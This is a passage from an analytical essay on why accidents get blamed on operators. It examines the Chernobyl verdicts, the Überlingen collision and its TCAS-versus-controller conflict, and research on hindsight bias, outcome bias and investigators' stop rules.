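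The Leningrad operators had also run their reactor with a margin well below 15 rods, which counts in the Chernobyl crew's favor under the substitution test. But this is only one other case, and it does not show how often operators kept to the limit when doing so was difficult. Shteynberg's commission also cited a comparison of the Chernobyl staff's personalities with those of staff at other plants, which found them "no better, but no worse". That makes it unlikely that the plant had unusually reckless people, but it does not show what other crews would have done that night.

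The positive scram appeared in late 1983, during startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's unit 4. The Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown after a reduction in power could add reactivity, and that further analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised to change the control rods. In the meantime, he recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a meter inside the core.

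Nobody put this limit into the operating rules, and the designer did not change the rods. INSAG thought people had widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The proposed limit was not very good anyway. Shteynberg's commission pointed out that a crew could have obeyed it and still had a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

These facts count heavily against the designers, but they also raise the question of whether the plant told its operators what it knew. If the startup tests at unit 4 had revealed the effect, and the chief designer had written to every plant, some people at Chernobyl had presumably heard of it. Dyatlov maintains that the documents available to operators never mentioned it. Both could be true if the warning reached the plant but not the control room. The operators on duty would then have been in much the same position as those at Three Mile Island, who never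 received the lessons of Davis-Besse.

Dyatlov says operators sometimes saw power alarms just after an emergency shutdown and dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them. He came to believe real surges had caused them. This is only his recollection, but it is plausible because the instruments that recorded power were too slow to register a brief surge.

After the accident, the authorities raised the reactors' minimum margin from 15 to 30 rods, installed up to 90 extra absorbers in each core and switched to richer fuel, which together reduced the void coefficient. They replaced the control rods with a type that left no water at the bottom, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. They also added an emergency system that could act within 2.5 seconds and a control-room display of the margin, and they required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. The 700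 MW minimum that the operators had been accused of violating was also introduced only after the accident.

Shteynberg's commission argued that these measures did not fit a verdict that blamed only the staff. Redesigns are weaker evidence of a design fault here than they were for the B-17 bomber, where pilots almost stopped making an error once the handles changed. After a disaster, engineers may fix everything they can think of, whether or not it mattered. But however careful the operators were, they could not have removed the water under the rods, and the designers had considered ways to do so before the accident.

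### What INSAG still held against the operators

In INSAG-7 the group gave more weight to the reactor's design and to the lack of what it called "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. But it said it was not retracting its first report, and it still thought that critical actions by the operators had been "most ill judged" and that the human factor was a major element in the accident.

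INSAG described the staff's on-the-spot changes to the test as the most reprehensible thing they had done. The written procedure called for at least 700 MW, but after the power had collapsed, the staff went ahead at 200 MW, with the reactor in a state that nobody had planned for or analyzed. INSAG wrote that they "did not stop and think". It thought they should have halted the test until somebody had properly evaluated the changes.

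INSAG also objected that almost all the control rods were at the top of the core, where they would have been slow to shut down the reactor even without their design flaw. It thought any responsible operator should avoid this instinctively. Leaving the emergency cooling off for 11 hours did not affect the accident, but INSAG took it as a sign of too little regard for safety systems, both among the staff and in their procedures.

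Dyatlov rejected nearly all of this. He was a witness, but he was also defending himself. He had written the test program and was in the control room during the test, where he suffered severe burns and a very high dose of radiation, and he was later imprisoned until 1990. In his 1995 article he says he chose 700 MW only because he expected the staff to check the main safety valves just before the test, which would require a lot of steam. When the power fell, he decided that 200 MW would be sufficient, and the plant's rules allowed operation at that level. INSAG believed the operators settled for 200 MW because they could not get back to 700, but Dyatlov says they could have.

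If Dyatlov is right about the rules and the reason for the original figure, the change was much less reckless than it sounds. But this does not really answer INSAG's objection that someone should have reviewed the new conditions before the test went ahead. Dyatlov had written the procedure, and he altered it himself in the middle of the night, after an unexplained loss of power. Even if the rules permitted 200 MW, it may still have been unwise to run this test at that power, with the reactor full of xenon and the operators struggling to keep its water level and pressure steady.

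If the staff had abandoned the test at 1:20 a.m. and pressed AZ-5, the reactor would probably still have exploded. Their decision to raise the power again after 12:28 mattered more, because it meant pulling out rods as the xenon built up. If they had let the reactor shut down then, they would probably have avoided the accident. INSAG's criticism is therefore strongest for the half hour after 12:28 and much weaker for the minutes just before the explosion.

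Dyatlov admits one mistake, that the staff overlooked the fall in the margin below 15 rods, but he says they had little chance of noticing it. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control panel and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a cycle, according to INSAG. Dyatlov says five minutes, but agrees that the equipment was useless while conditions were changing. An operator controlling the reactor at low power might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. Soviet safety rules required an alarm for dangerous conditions, but the designers had not provided one for the margin.

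He also argues that the mistake mattered little. By his figures, the reactor would already have gained 2.5 to 3 percent in reactivity from losing its water, and the drop from 15 rods to 8 added only 0.14 percentage points. This is a reasonable point about steam, but it leaves out the effect of the rods during a shutdown. On the calculations that Shteynberg's commission cited, a shutdown with a margin of 15 rods would have begun to reduce reactivity weakly, while one with 7 would have increased it for eight seconds. The missing rods may therefore have made the difference between a poor shutdown and a catastrophic one. The operators could not have known this, which is a good defense against blame, but the violation could still have been an important cause of the accident.

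In 1991 Dyatlov concluded that the design was "the sole reason" for the accident. That goes too far, as the 1986 verdict did, because the explosion required both the reactor's flaws and the crew's withdrawal of nearly all the rods. Shteynberg's commission, which did more than anyone to expose the design, still said that the staff's errors had initiated the accident and that the design had made the consequences disproportionate. Dyatlov argued more convincingly that in a reactor that met Soviet standards, the same errors would at worst have led to an unplanned shutdown. INSAG would have been less confident of that, with nearly all the rods withdrawn. But the crew could reasonably have expected the risk they took to lead to trouble with the test or an automatic shutdown, not to an explosion when they pressed the emergency button.

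### Why the first verdict lasted

The 1986 account made a good impression. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the delegation's report "very frank", while noting that it placed heavy blame on the staff. The frankness was partly real, since the delegation admitted to weaknesses in the design, but observers did not necessarily give these much weight. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, an IAEA safety analyst said before the Vienna meeting began that the accident "certainly was human error". Because the Soviet government admitted so much about its own plant and staff, it may have seemed unlikely to be hiding something worse.

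In his interview, about thirty years after INSAG-7, Shteynberg explains why he thinks the old verdict has survived. The Soviet account appeared while the whole world was paying attention, but the correction came out years later in a technical report that few people outside the industry read. Saying that the operators broke the rules is also easier than explaining void coefficients. And the true sequence is hard to believe. He compares it to a car that accelerates after the driver brakes and switches off the engine.

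The interviewer, Michael Long, adds that Western nuclear spokesmen had their own reasons to accept the Soviet version, because they needed to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen at home. This can only be part of the explanation, because they also stressed how different the RBMK was from Western reactors, which drew attention to its design. Both men offer informed opinions about why the 1986 account persists, but no evidence of how many people still believe it.

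The wording of the correction probably did not help. The IAEA's short summary of INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), says that INSAG "stands by the general conclusions" about the causes in its first report, but the same paragraph says that it has shifted its emphasis from the staff to the faulty rods and safety systems. Dyatlov thought that INSAG had felt bound by what it wrote in 1986. Shteynberg is more forgiving, saying that its members had relied on false information. He also says that people from the organizations that designed the RBMK still publish accusations against the operators, though he concedes that some may be justified.

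## What if the automatic instruction was correct and the crew disobeyed it?

The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading gauge, and at Chernobyl the automatic shutdowns would probably not have saved the reactor. The crew of the Russian airliner that collided with a cargo plane over Überlingen seem to have neither excuse, because their warning system was working and they kept descending after they heard its instruction to climb.

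The collision happened on the night of July 1, 2002. The airliner, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The cargo plane, a DHL Boeing 757, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. All 71 people died. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled air traffic in that part of German airspace.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, gives two immediate causes. The controller in Zurich noticed too late that the planes were converging, and the Tupolev's crew followed his order to descend even after the warning system had instructed them to climb. It also gives systemic causes: the rules about the warning system were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the air traffic control company had let controllers work alone at night for years.

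### How TCAS gives two planes opposite instructions

The warning system was TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which works independently of controllers and ground equipment. It sends radio signals to nearby planes, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to estimate where each plane is heading and how soon it will be closest. At cruising altitude, pilots hear a first alert, "traffic, traffic", about 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that they can look for the other plane. About 35 seconds before the closest approach, they hear a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, which they must carry out themselves.

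If both planes have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The Tupolev and the Boeing were both at about 36,000 feet, with the Boeing some 50 feet lower. TCAS therefore instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, so that their paths would not cross. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the planes would have passed each other safely if both crews had complied.

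The Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev did not descend too. When the Tupolev did descend, the Boeing's crew flew toward the danger by obeying their advisory. A pilot who goes against an advisory therefore gives up his own protection and makes it dangerous for the other crew to obey theirs.

The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would also have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Either safety system could have kept the planes apart, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

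TCAS could in principle have reversed its instructions, but the version on both planes did this only if the plane that started higher was now more than 100 feet below the other. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so each crew heard a stronger version of its original instruction.

### The last minute

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat under supervision, because he was still qualifying for flights to Barcelona. The instructor on his right, the airline's chief pilot, was in charge and handled the radio. A copilot with no official duties on this flight sat behind them. The crew could see the Boeing on their TCAS display and had been discussing it for more than a minute before the first alert.

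| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic". The planes are about 10 nautical miles apart. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. Before he finishes, the instructor orders the descent. |
| 21:34:56 | The commander pushes the Tupolev's nose down. At the same moment, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing, whose captain complies within seconds. |
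| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out, "It says climb". The instructor answers, "He is guiding us down". The copilot asks, "Descend?" |
| 21:35:02 | The commander briefly pulls back on the control column. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order. The commander pushes the nose down again and the instructor acknowledges the order. |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's crew hear "increase descent". |
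| 21:35:12 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other plane is ahead to their right. It is ahead to their left. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's pilots report a "TCAS descent". The controller, busy with a third plane, does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's crew hear "increase climb". The copilot repeats that it says to climb. |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet. |

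The order of events probably mattered a great deal. The controller spoke seven seconds before the advisory, and the Tupolev was already starting down when the crew heard "climb". The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

When the commander pulled back on the control column, he may have been starting to obey the advisory, though the investigators thought he was only adjusting the descent. The controller then repeated his order because nobody had acknowledged the first one. The crew probably hadn't replied because they were disagreeing about what to do, and the repeated order ended the disagreement.

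The crew could not have settled the question by looking outside. They had seen the Boeing's lights, but the planes were approaching each other at about 710 knots on a dark night. Neither crew could judge the other plane's height or distance until the last few seconds.

### Two authorities and no clear priority

Pilots normally have to obey controllers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had not clearly explained what pilots should do when a controller's order contradicted TCAS. Its operating procedures left pilots free to exercise "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. ICAO did warn against maneuvering opposite to an advisory, but it put the warning in a volume made up mainly of technical specifications.

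The Tupolev's manual was contradictory. One passage ranked the crew's lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. Another described TCAS as a help when the crew had no contact with a controller. But the manual also prohibited any maneuver contrary to a TCAS advisory.

The BFU judged the manual too ambiguous, and it was too ambiguous about priorities. Its prohibition, though, was specific and covered exactly what the crew did. But to comply with it, they would have had to disobey a controller, and the manual didn't state which of the two obligations came first.

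Clearer guidance existed elsewhere. In 1998 a group of European aviation authorities had advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's order conflicted with it. The advice had no legal force for either plane because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, belonged to the group. The United States had required TCAS on larger airliners since 1993. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written from an American pilot's point of view, says that pilots who learned TCAS in the United States had always given it priority over controllers' orders. A crew trained that way would therefore probably have followed TCAS.

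The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but they had never practiced responding to an advisory in a simulator. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the instructor had made only four flights abroad with it in the first half of 2002. According to the airline, neither he nor the commander had ever faced a real TCAS event. The Boeing's pilots had practiced in a simulator, but their exercises had never included a controller's order that contradicted the advisory.

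### One controller at night

Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich. At about 21:15, one of them went to rest in a lounge, out of calling distance. Skyguide's managers had known about this arrangement for years and tolerated it. The controller who stayed, Peter Nielsen, was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace and some of the supervisor's duties.

Technicians had just begun work on the computer system, which disabled a visual alert that would have warned Nielsen about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know it was off. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

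The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighboring control centers, and the backup telephone system had a fault. At 21:33:24 an alert warned controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, that the planes were converging. They tried eleven times to call Zurich. The lines came back less than a minute before the collision, but Nielsen did not answer the calls that followed, probably because nobody had told him the telephones were working again.

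The controller was also handling a delayed Airbus that was approaching Friedrichshafen. He spent time trying to phone the airport and had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar scales. An order to the Tupolev at 21:33:49 would have kept the planes the required distance apart, but he gave it a minute later.

Skyguide had written rules for controllers working alone, but they applied to daytime shifts. The BFU's appendices show that the rules required functioning radar, communications and visual alerts, and a supervisor who checked the traffic frequently. None of these conditions was met that night. The company had therefore recognized what a lone controller needed but still allowed one to work without it.

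### A warning from Japan

Another crew had made the same choice seventeen months earlier, on January 31, 2001, when two Japan Airlines planes nearly collided off Shizuoka Prefecture. According to FlightGlobal, there was little doubt that air traffic control had confused their call signs. Fullbrook (2002) reports that the crew of a Boeing 747 continued a descent the controller had cleared, despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The crew of the other plane, a DC-10, followed its TCAS instruction to descend.

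Fullbrook puts the gap between the two aircraft at 10 meters, although the official estimate was 20 to 60 meters vertically and more than 100 horizontally. According to SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001 (Legal Process)* (2022), the 747's crew prevented the collision with a sudden maneuver that injured 100 people. The Aviation Safety Network gives the time of the near-collision as 15:55. Daylight probably helped the pilots judge when to act, whereas the crews over Überlingen were flying at night.

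The Japanese case supports the Tupolev's crew under the substitution test, because a crew from another country and airline also obeyed the controller when given the same contradictory instructions. But crews who obeyed TCAS in such a conflict were much less likely to end up in an accident report, so two cases cannot show how often crews obeyed the controller.

The warning did not lead to a new international rule in time. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes three recommendations that investigators made to the Japanese government that June: review communication between pilots and controllers, consider better training for controllers, and study how pilots react to collision warnings. A pilot elsewhere would not have learned from any of these which instruction to follow.

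In their final report, in July 2002, the investigators did ask ICAO to give TCAS priority, but the collision over Überlingen had already happened. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* implies that they asked before the collision, but FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident* dates the request to the final report.

### Changes to the rules and the software

The BFU similarly recommended in October 2002 that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whether a contrary order came before, during or after it, unless doing so was too dangerous. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra.

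In its final report six months later, the BFU still asked ICAO to make all its documents consistent. It also asked for a system that would send advisories to controllers automatically. With such a system, Nielsen would not have needed a radio call to learn that the Boeing was descending.

Changing the software took longer. Before the collision, engineers had developed a modification, called CP 112, that made it easier for TCAS to reverse its instructions. Eurocontrol calculated that the modified system would have reversed them over Überlingen, and that the planes would have had enough vertical separation if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversed instruction. A later form of the change became part of TCAS version 7.1, which the standards body approved in 2008. The European Union required existing airliners to have it by December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

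The rule makes a crew less likely to disobey. If one crew disobeys anyway, the software can protect both planes, but only if the other crew follows the reversed instruction.

### The prosecutions

In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine. Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died in the Tupolev, had killed Nielsen in February 2004, so Nielsen was not among the defendants. Kaloyev received an eight-year prison sentence, later reduced to five and a quarter years.

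The controller and both crews were dead, so no one can know whom prosecutors in the Skyguide case would have charged if they had lived. The verdict therefore does not show that the court chose to blame the organization rather than the operators.

Japanese police sought charges against the 747's captain and two controllers. Mainichi Shimbun's *JAL pilot, 2 controllers face charges over near-miss* (2003) reports that the case against the captain was based on his failure to follow TCAS. This was harsh, since ICAO's procedures at the time of the near-collision left such decisions to the captain's judgment. Prosecutors charged only the controllers. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2006, but an appeals court convicted them in 2008 and gave them suspended sentences, which Japan's Supreme Court upheld in 2010.

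### What remains open to criticism

The Tupolev's crew knew what TCAS had instructed and had to decide whether a controller could overrule it. Nielsen, the controller, could normally see and direct both planes, he had spoken first, and he sounded urgent. Trusting him was understandable for pilots who had never received a real TCAS advisory.

The Tupolev crew's mistake was also much easier to prevent than the one at Three Mile Island. The crew only needed to know which instruction took priority, without having to diagnose anything, and they could have learned that from one clear sentence in their manual. This makes the rule-writers' failure look worse, especially since regulators elsewhere had already written that sentence.

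How the instructor handled the copilot's objection is harder to defend. The copilot pointed out the contradiction within about three seconds of the advisory, while there was still time to act on it. The instructor was qualified to teach crew cooperation, but he answered with a decision, without discussion. The BFU could not establish whether he trusted the controller more, doubted that TCAS could overrule him, or did not realize that the other plane would be descending. He had passed the TCAS course, and the last of these points is basic to how the system works.

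He could also have leveled the Tupolev off when the copilot spoke, which would have been safer than choosing between the two instructions. The Boeing lost about 1,100 feet between the advisory and the collision, so the planes would probably have missed each other by several hundred feet. Nobody in the Tupolev's cockpit told the controller about the advisory, though they had very little time.

Three countries involved in the investigation published objections to its conclusions, and each shifted criticism away from its own side. Switzerland wanted the causes to include the Tupolev's descent below 35,000 feet, the altitude the controller had assigned. The crew did descend below that altitude, and leveling off there might have been just enough to prevent the collision, but they were only 110 feet below it. Bahrain wanted more criticism of Skyguide's management and of teamwork in the Tupolev's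 cockpit.

Russia argued that its crew could not have followed the advisory because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller, Nielsen, had told them of traffic above. But according to the recorded data, they were still close to 36,000 feet when they first heard "climb" and reached 35,500 about twenty seconds later. Nielsen also wrongly told them that the Boeing was to their right, which probably added to the confusion, but they had already made their choice by then.

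Nielsen made other mistakes. The BFU thought one controller could have handled three planes safely. He had both planes on his radar, but he missed the conflict for more than four minutes after the Tupolev's crew first called him. After giving his order, he turned back to the Airbus without checking that the planes were separating. He also had not read the notices about the night's technical work, although these did not explain which warnings he would lose. Most of these are lapses that a second controller or a working alert is meant to catch, so they count at least as heavily against the managers who left him without either.

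FlightGlobal summarized the final report in its headline, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Russia disagreed, arguing that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller order the Tupolev down and could have avoided the collision. The captain could have heard the first order, but it ended just as his own advisory began, and he was alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory. To act on it, he would have had to work out within seconds that the other plane was descending toward his path, and then disobey TCAS himself.

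## Why do observers and investigators settle on the operator?

People who judge an accident know how it ended, which makes the danger look more obvious and the operators' decisions look worse than they did at the time. Investigators also tend to stop tracing causes once they reach a person, and some of the organizations involved benefit when they do. The evidence about hindsight, mostly from experiments, is fairly strong, but there is less evidence about investigators' habits and organizations' motives.

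### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975. Israeli students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was told nothing about the result. Each of the other four groups was told that a different outcome had occurred, so three of those four groups were misinformed.

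Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than people who had read nothing about the result. The differences averaged 10.8 percentage points. The largest was 23.4 points, when students who believed the British had won gave that outcome a 57 percent probability and those who did not know the result gave it 34 percent.

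Readers' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts seemed important to them. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Readers who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

Changing an estimate after learning the result can be reasonable, because the result of a war can teach people something about the two armies. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told it. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Accident investigators have much the same task,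 because they have to work out what the operators could have foreseen.

A difference of about ten points would not by itself make a sensible decision look like a blunder. Hindsight also changes which facts seem important, and that probably matters more. At Three Mile Island, the hot discharge pipe and the water in the sump stand out partly because we now know that both came from the stuck valve. The crew had to pick them out among more than 100 alarms. The Davis-Besse crew found their leak without knowing how the event would end, so their experience is a better guide to what operators could have noticed than anyone's later sense that the signs were obvious.

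Fischhoff also found that learning an outcome had proportionally more effect when people who hadn't learned it thought it unlikely. This might make the bias worse for disasters, which are unlikely. But he measured the effect by dividing the odds given by people who knew the outcome by the odds given by people who didn't. If the estimate from those who didn't know happened to be low, the outcome would look unlikely and the effect would look large, so the finding is weaker than it seems.

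Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people, using the version in which people try to ignore the outcome. They found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which means that the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 73 percent of people who don't know it would.

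*Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. The combined effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12 standard deviations, which would reduce the 73 percent to about 55. This study and the other failed replication (Pinto, 2024) both looked at symptoms of depression, so they may belong to the same project.

The bias has also appeared in quite different experiments. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. Woods and colleagues cite similar results among medical practitioners rating possible diagnoses. Hindsight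 bias is therefore probably real, but the replications leave its size uncertain.

It is also unclear how well these figures apply to accident inquiries, in which investigators spend months on a case and learn far more than they would from a short passage. The extra information might reduce the bias or make it worse. Accident reports provide causal explanations, and Woods and colleagues describe an experiment in which people showed more hindsight bias when they had such an explanation for an outcome than when the outcome was due to chance.

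### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. It can occur even when the judge knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

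Across seven such pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70 points. This may be an underestimate, because each student saw both versions of every case and many said they remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. They found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in either of the hindsight replications. Even people who said outcomes should not count showed an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is imprecise.

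Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether most people in the same situation would have chosen the operation, and the answers depended on how the operation had turned out. This is a reason to distrust substitution tests in which peers only imagine what others would have done.

Professional experience does not seem to remove the bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. According to Woods and Cook, the anesthesiologists rated the same care as less appropriate when the outcome was worse. Woods and Cook call the milder outcomes neutral, but those patients had been injured too, so the reviewers were responding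 to the severity of the injury and not simply to whether something had gone wrong.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports a similar experiment with 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine. In three of four cases, the doctors rated the care lower after a bad outcome. In the fourth, a patient with a headache had received excellent care, and the doctors rated it equally good whatever the outcome. One case is not much evidence, but outcomes plausibly influence people most when a decision is open to argument, as decisions to override a safety system usually are.

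A digest by the British Psychological Society describes experiments by Walmsley and Gilbey in which pilots judged other pilots' decisions to fly. The judges tended to rate a decision much more harshly when the flight crashed, although the information available before takeoff was the same. Expert pilots did no better than the others. A reply, *Sorry to say, but pilots' decisions were not irrational* (2016), disputes that the results show pilots are biased.

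An outcome can sometimes be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often does not know what the decision-maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes and we know nothing else, it is reasonable to suspect a bad decision. The outcome is especially useful when the people involved have a reason to mislead investigators. But this justification weakens during an inquiry, because once investigators have the cockpit recordings or control room data, the outcome adds little evidence about whether the operators' decision was reasonable.

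Outcome bias also makes bad decisions look good when nothing terrible follows. Walmsley and Gilbey worried that pilots who fly in unwise weather without coming to harm will think their decision was sound. Something similar may have happened after Davis-Besse, where the crew stopped the emergency cooling but the reactor survived.

Telling people about hindsight bias does not protect them from it. According to Woods and colleagues, it works better to have them explain how each of the other outcomes could have happened, or list reasons for and against each one. An investigator could easily do this for Überlingen, where the controller's order would have kept the planes apart if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well. Working through that possibility makes the Tupolev crew's trust in the controller easier to understand, though it would not show that they were right to descend.

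### Where investigators stop

Hindsight can make designers and managers look foolish too, so it does not fully explain why verdicts settle on operators. Another explanation is the investigator's stop rule, the often unstated criterion for when to stop tracing causes further back. Investigators need one because every cause has earlier causes. In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), Rasmussen argued that they stop when they reach something unusual but familiar that reasonably explains the accident and has a known remedy. An operator's mistake usually meets these conditions, because managers can retrain or replace the operator.

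Woods and colleagues add practical reasons. Somebody is nearly always close to the accident in time and place. Investigators who want to go back further than that person have to reconstruct what he noticed, knew and was trying to do, which is difficult because little of it leaves a record. People also get used to these systems working well. They credit the design and overlook the operators who keep preventing trouble, so when something goes wrong, the operator looks like the weak part.

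Woods and Cook give an early example of blaming the nearest person and looking no further. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations did not agree. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the problem and found that observers differed widely. They had to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against a hairline in the telescope. Dismissing Kinnebrook did not remove this difficulty, and astronomers made progress only by redesigning the instruments and the task.

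The military investigators who blamed pilots for crashes in the 1940s had a better argument. They could show that the planes were flyable, that the pilots had the information they needed, and that other pilots flew the same planes successfully. This looks like the substitution test, but the investigators compared crashes when they should have compared errors. Fitts and Jones found that other pilots also misread the instruments and moved the wrong controls. Those pilots usually noticed in time, or nothing else went wrong at the same moment.

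Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). They found that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which a practical remedy was already available. This supports Rasmussen, although the study was small and relied on investigators' own accounts. Most of the pressures that limited investigations were more like the organizational problems behind accidents than like faulty reasoning.

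Stopping at causes that someone can fix is often sensible, since most investigations aim to prevent another accident. It doesn't have to mean blaming the operator. Chapanis's rubber wheel on the B-17's landing-gear control was a cheap, available remedy that changed the plane instead of the pilot. Rasmussen's rule favors an operator-error verdict mainly where the people in charge find it easier to retrain or discipline someone than to rebuild something.

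An investigator's training and manuals also influence where he looks. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), the same three researchers examined eight investigation manuals. Each relied on assumptions about how accidents happen, and they argued that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions. Read and colleagues similarly argue that an analyst using a psychological model of how one person processes information will find faults in perception, memory or decision-making, while an analyst using a model of people working with machines is more likely to find a mismatch between the two.

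### What the percentages count

These habits affect the statistics that attribute 50 to 90 percent of accidents to human failure. Such a figure depends on how many accidents involved a mistake, which causes investigators looked for, and how they chose among them. Suppose that 100 accidents each required both an operator's mistake and a design fault. One analyst could correctly report that human error contributed to all 100, and another that bad design did. If the analysts had to name one main cause for each accident, the totals would depend mostly on their preferences.

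The NRC filed Davis-Besse under valve malfunctions, but its inspectors attributed Three Mile Island mostly to human error. A tally of these classifications would count one equipment failure and one operator error, although the two crews did nearly the same thing.

Classification schemes can also steer investigators toward the operator. Read and colleagues reviewed widely available methods for analyzing human error and found that none took the whole system as its subject. One of these methods, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, began in aviation and has spread to shipping, mining and railways. Its four levels are unsafe acts, the conditions that precede them, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. Investigators can use it to record a manager's contribution, but it still treats accidents mainly as unsafe acts and what led to them.

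People also overstate what these figures show. Read and colleagues note that others have taken the American road safety agency's figure for drivers to mean that human error causes 94 percent of serious accidents. In *People or systems?* (2009), Holden reviewed American investigators' reports on airline accidents and found that nearly all attributed the accident at least partly to people, and that most gave no other kind of cause.

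People make mistakes before many accidents, and it can be useful to know how often. But a figure of 94 percent does not show that drivers are careless, or that better roads and cars would prevent only the other 6 percent of crashes.

### Who benefits, and who gets the blame

Perrow suspected that owners and managers prefer an accident they can blame on one faulty part or person. The utility at Three Mile Island at first counted its operators' failures among the causes. Its interests changed when it sued the manufacturer, and it then maintained that an operator had corrected the main mistake before the worst damage. Perrow's account would predict this change of position, though the company may have sincerely revised its view.

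Financial interests cannot explain why students with nothing at stake blame people for bad luck. In an experiment by Walster that Baron and Hershey discuss, subjects held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Walster suggested that people want to believe they can control events, and if bad decisions cause disasters, better decisions can prevent them. However, Baron and Hershey warn that a question about responsibility may instead measure how much punishment people think is appropriate. Punishing people more for worse harm can make sense, since it is often hard to find out what they knew and serious harm may be a sign of negligence.

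Critics of operator-error verdicts have interests too. Woods and colleagues conclude that nobody in this field is a detached observer. They admit that a researcher who blames an organization for a disaster is claiming a right to redesign the jobs of hundreds of workers and managers. The researcher's conclusions may also be used in lawsuits over who should pay.

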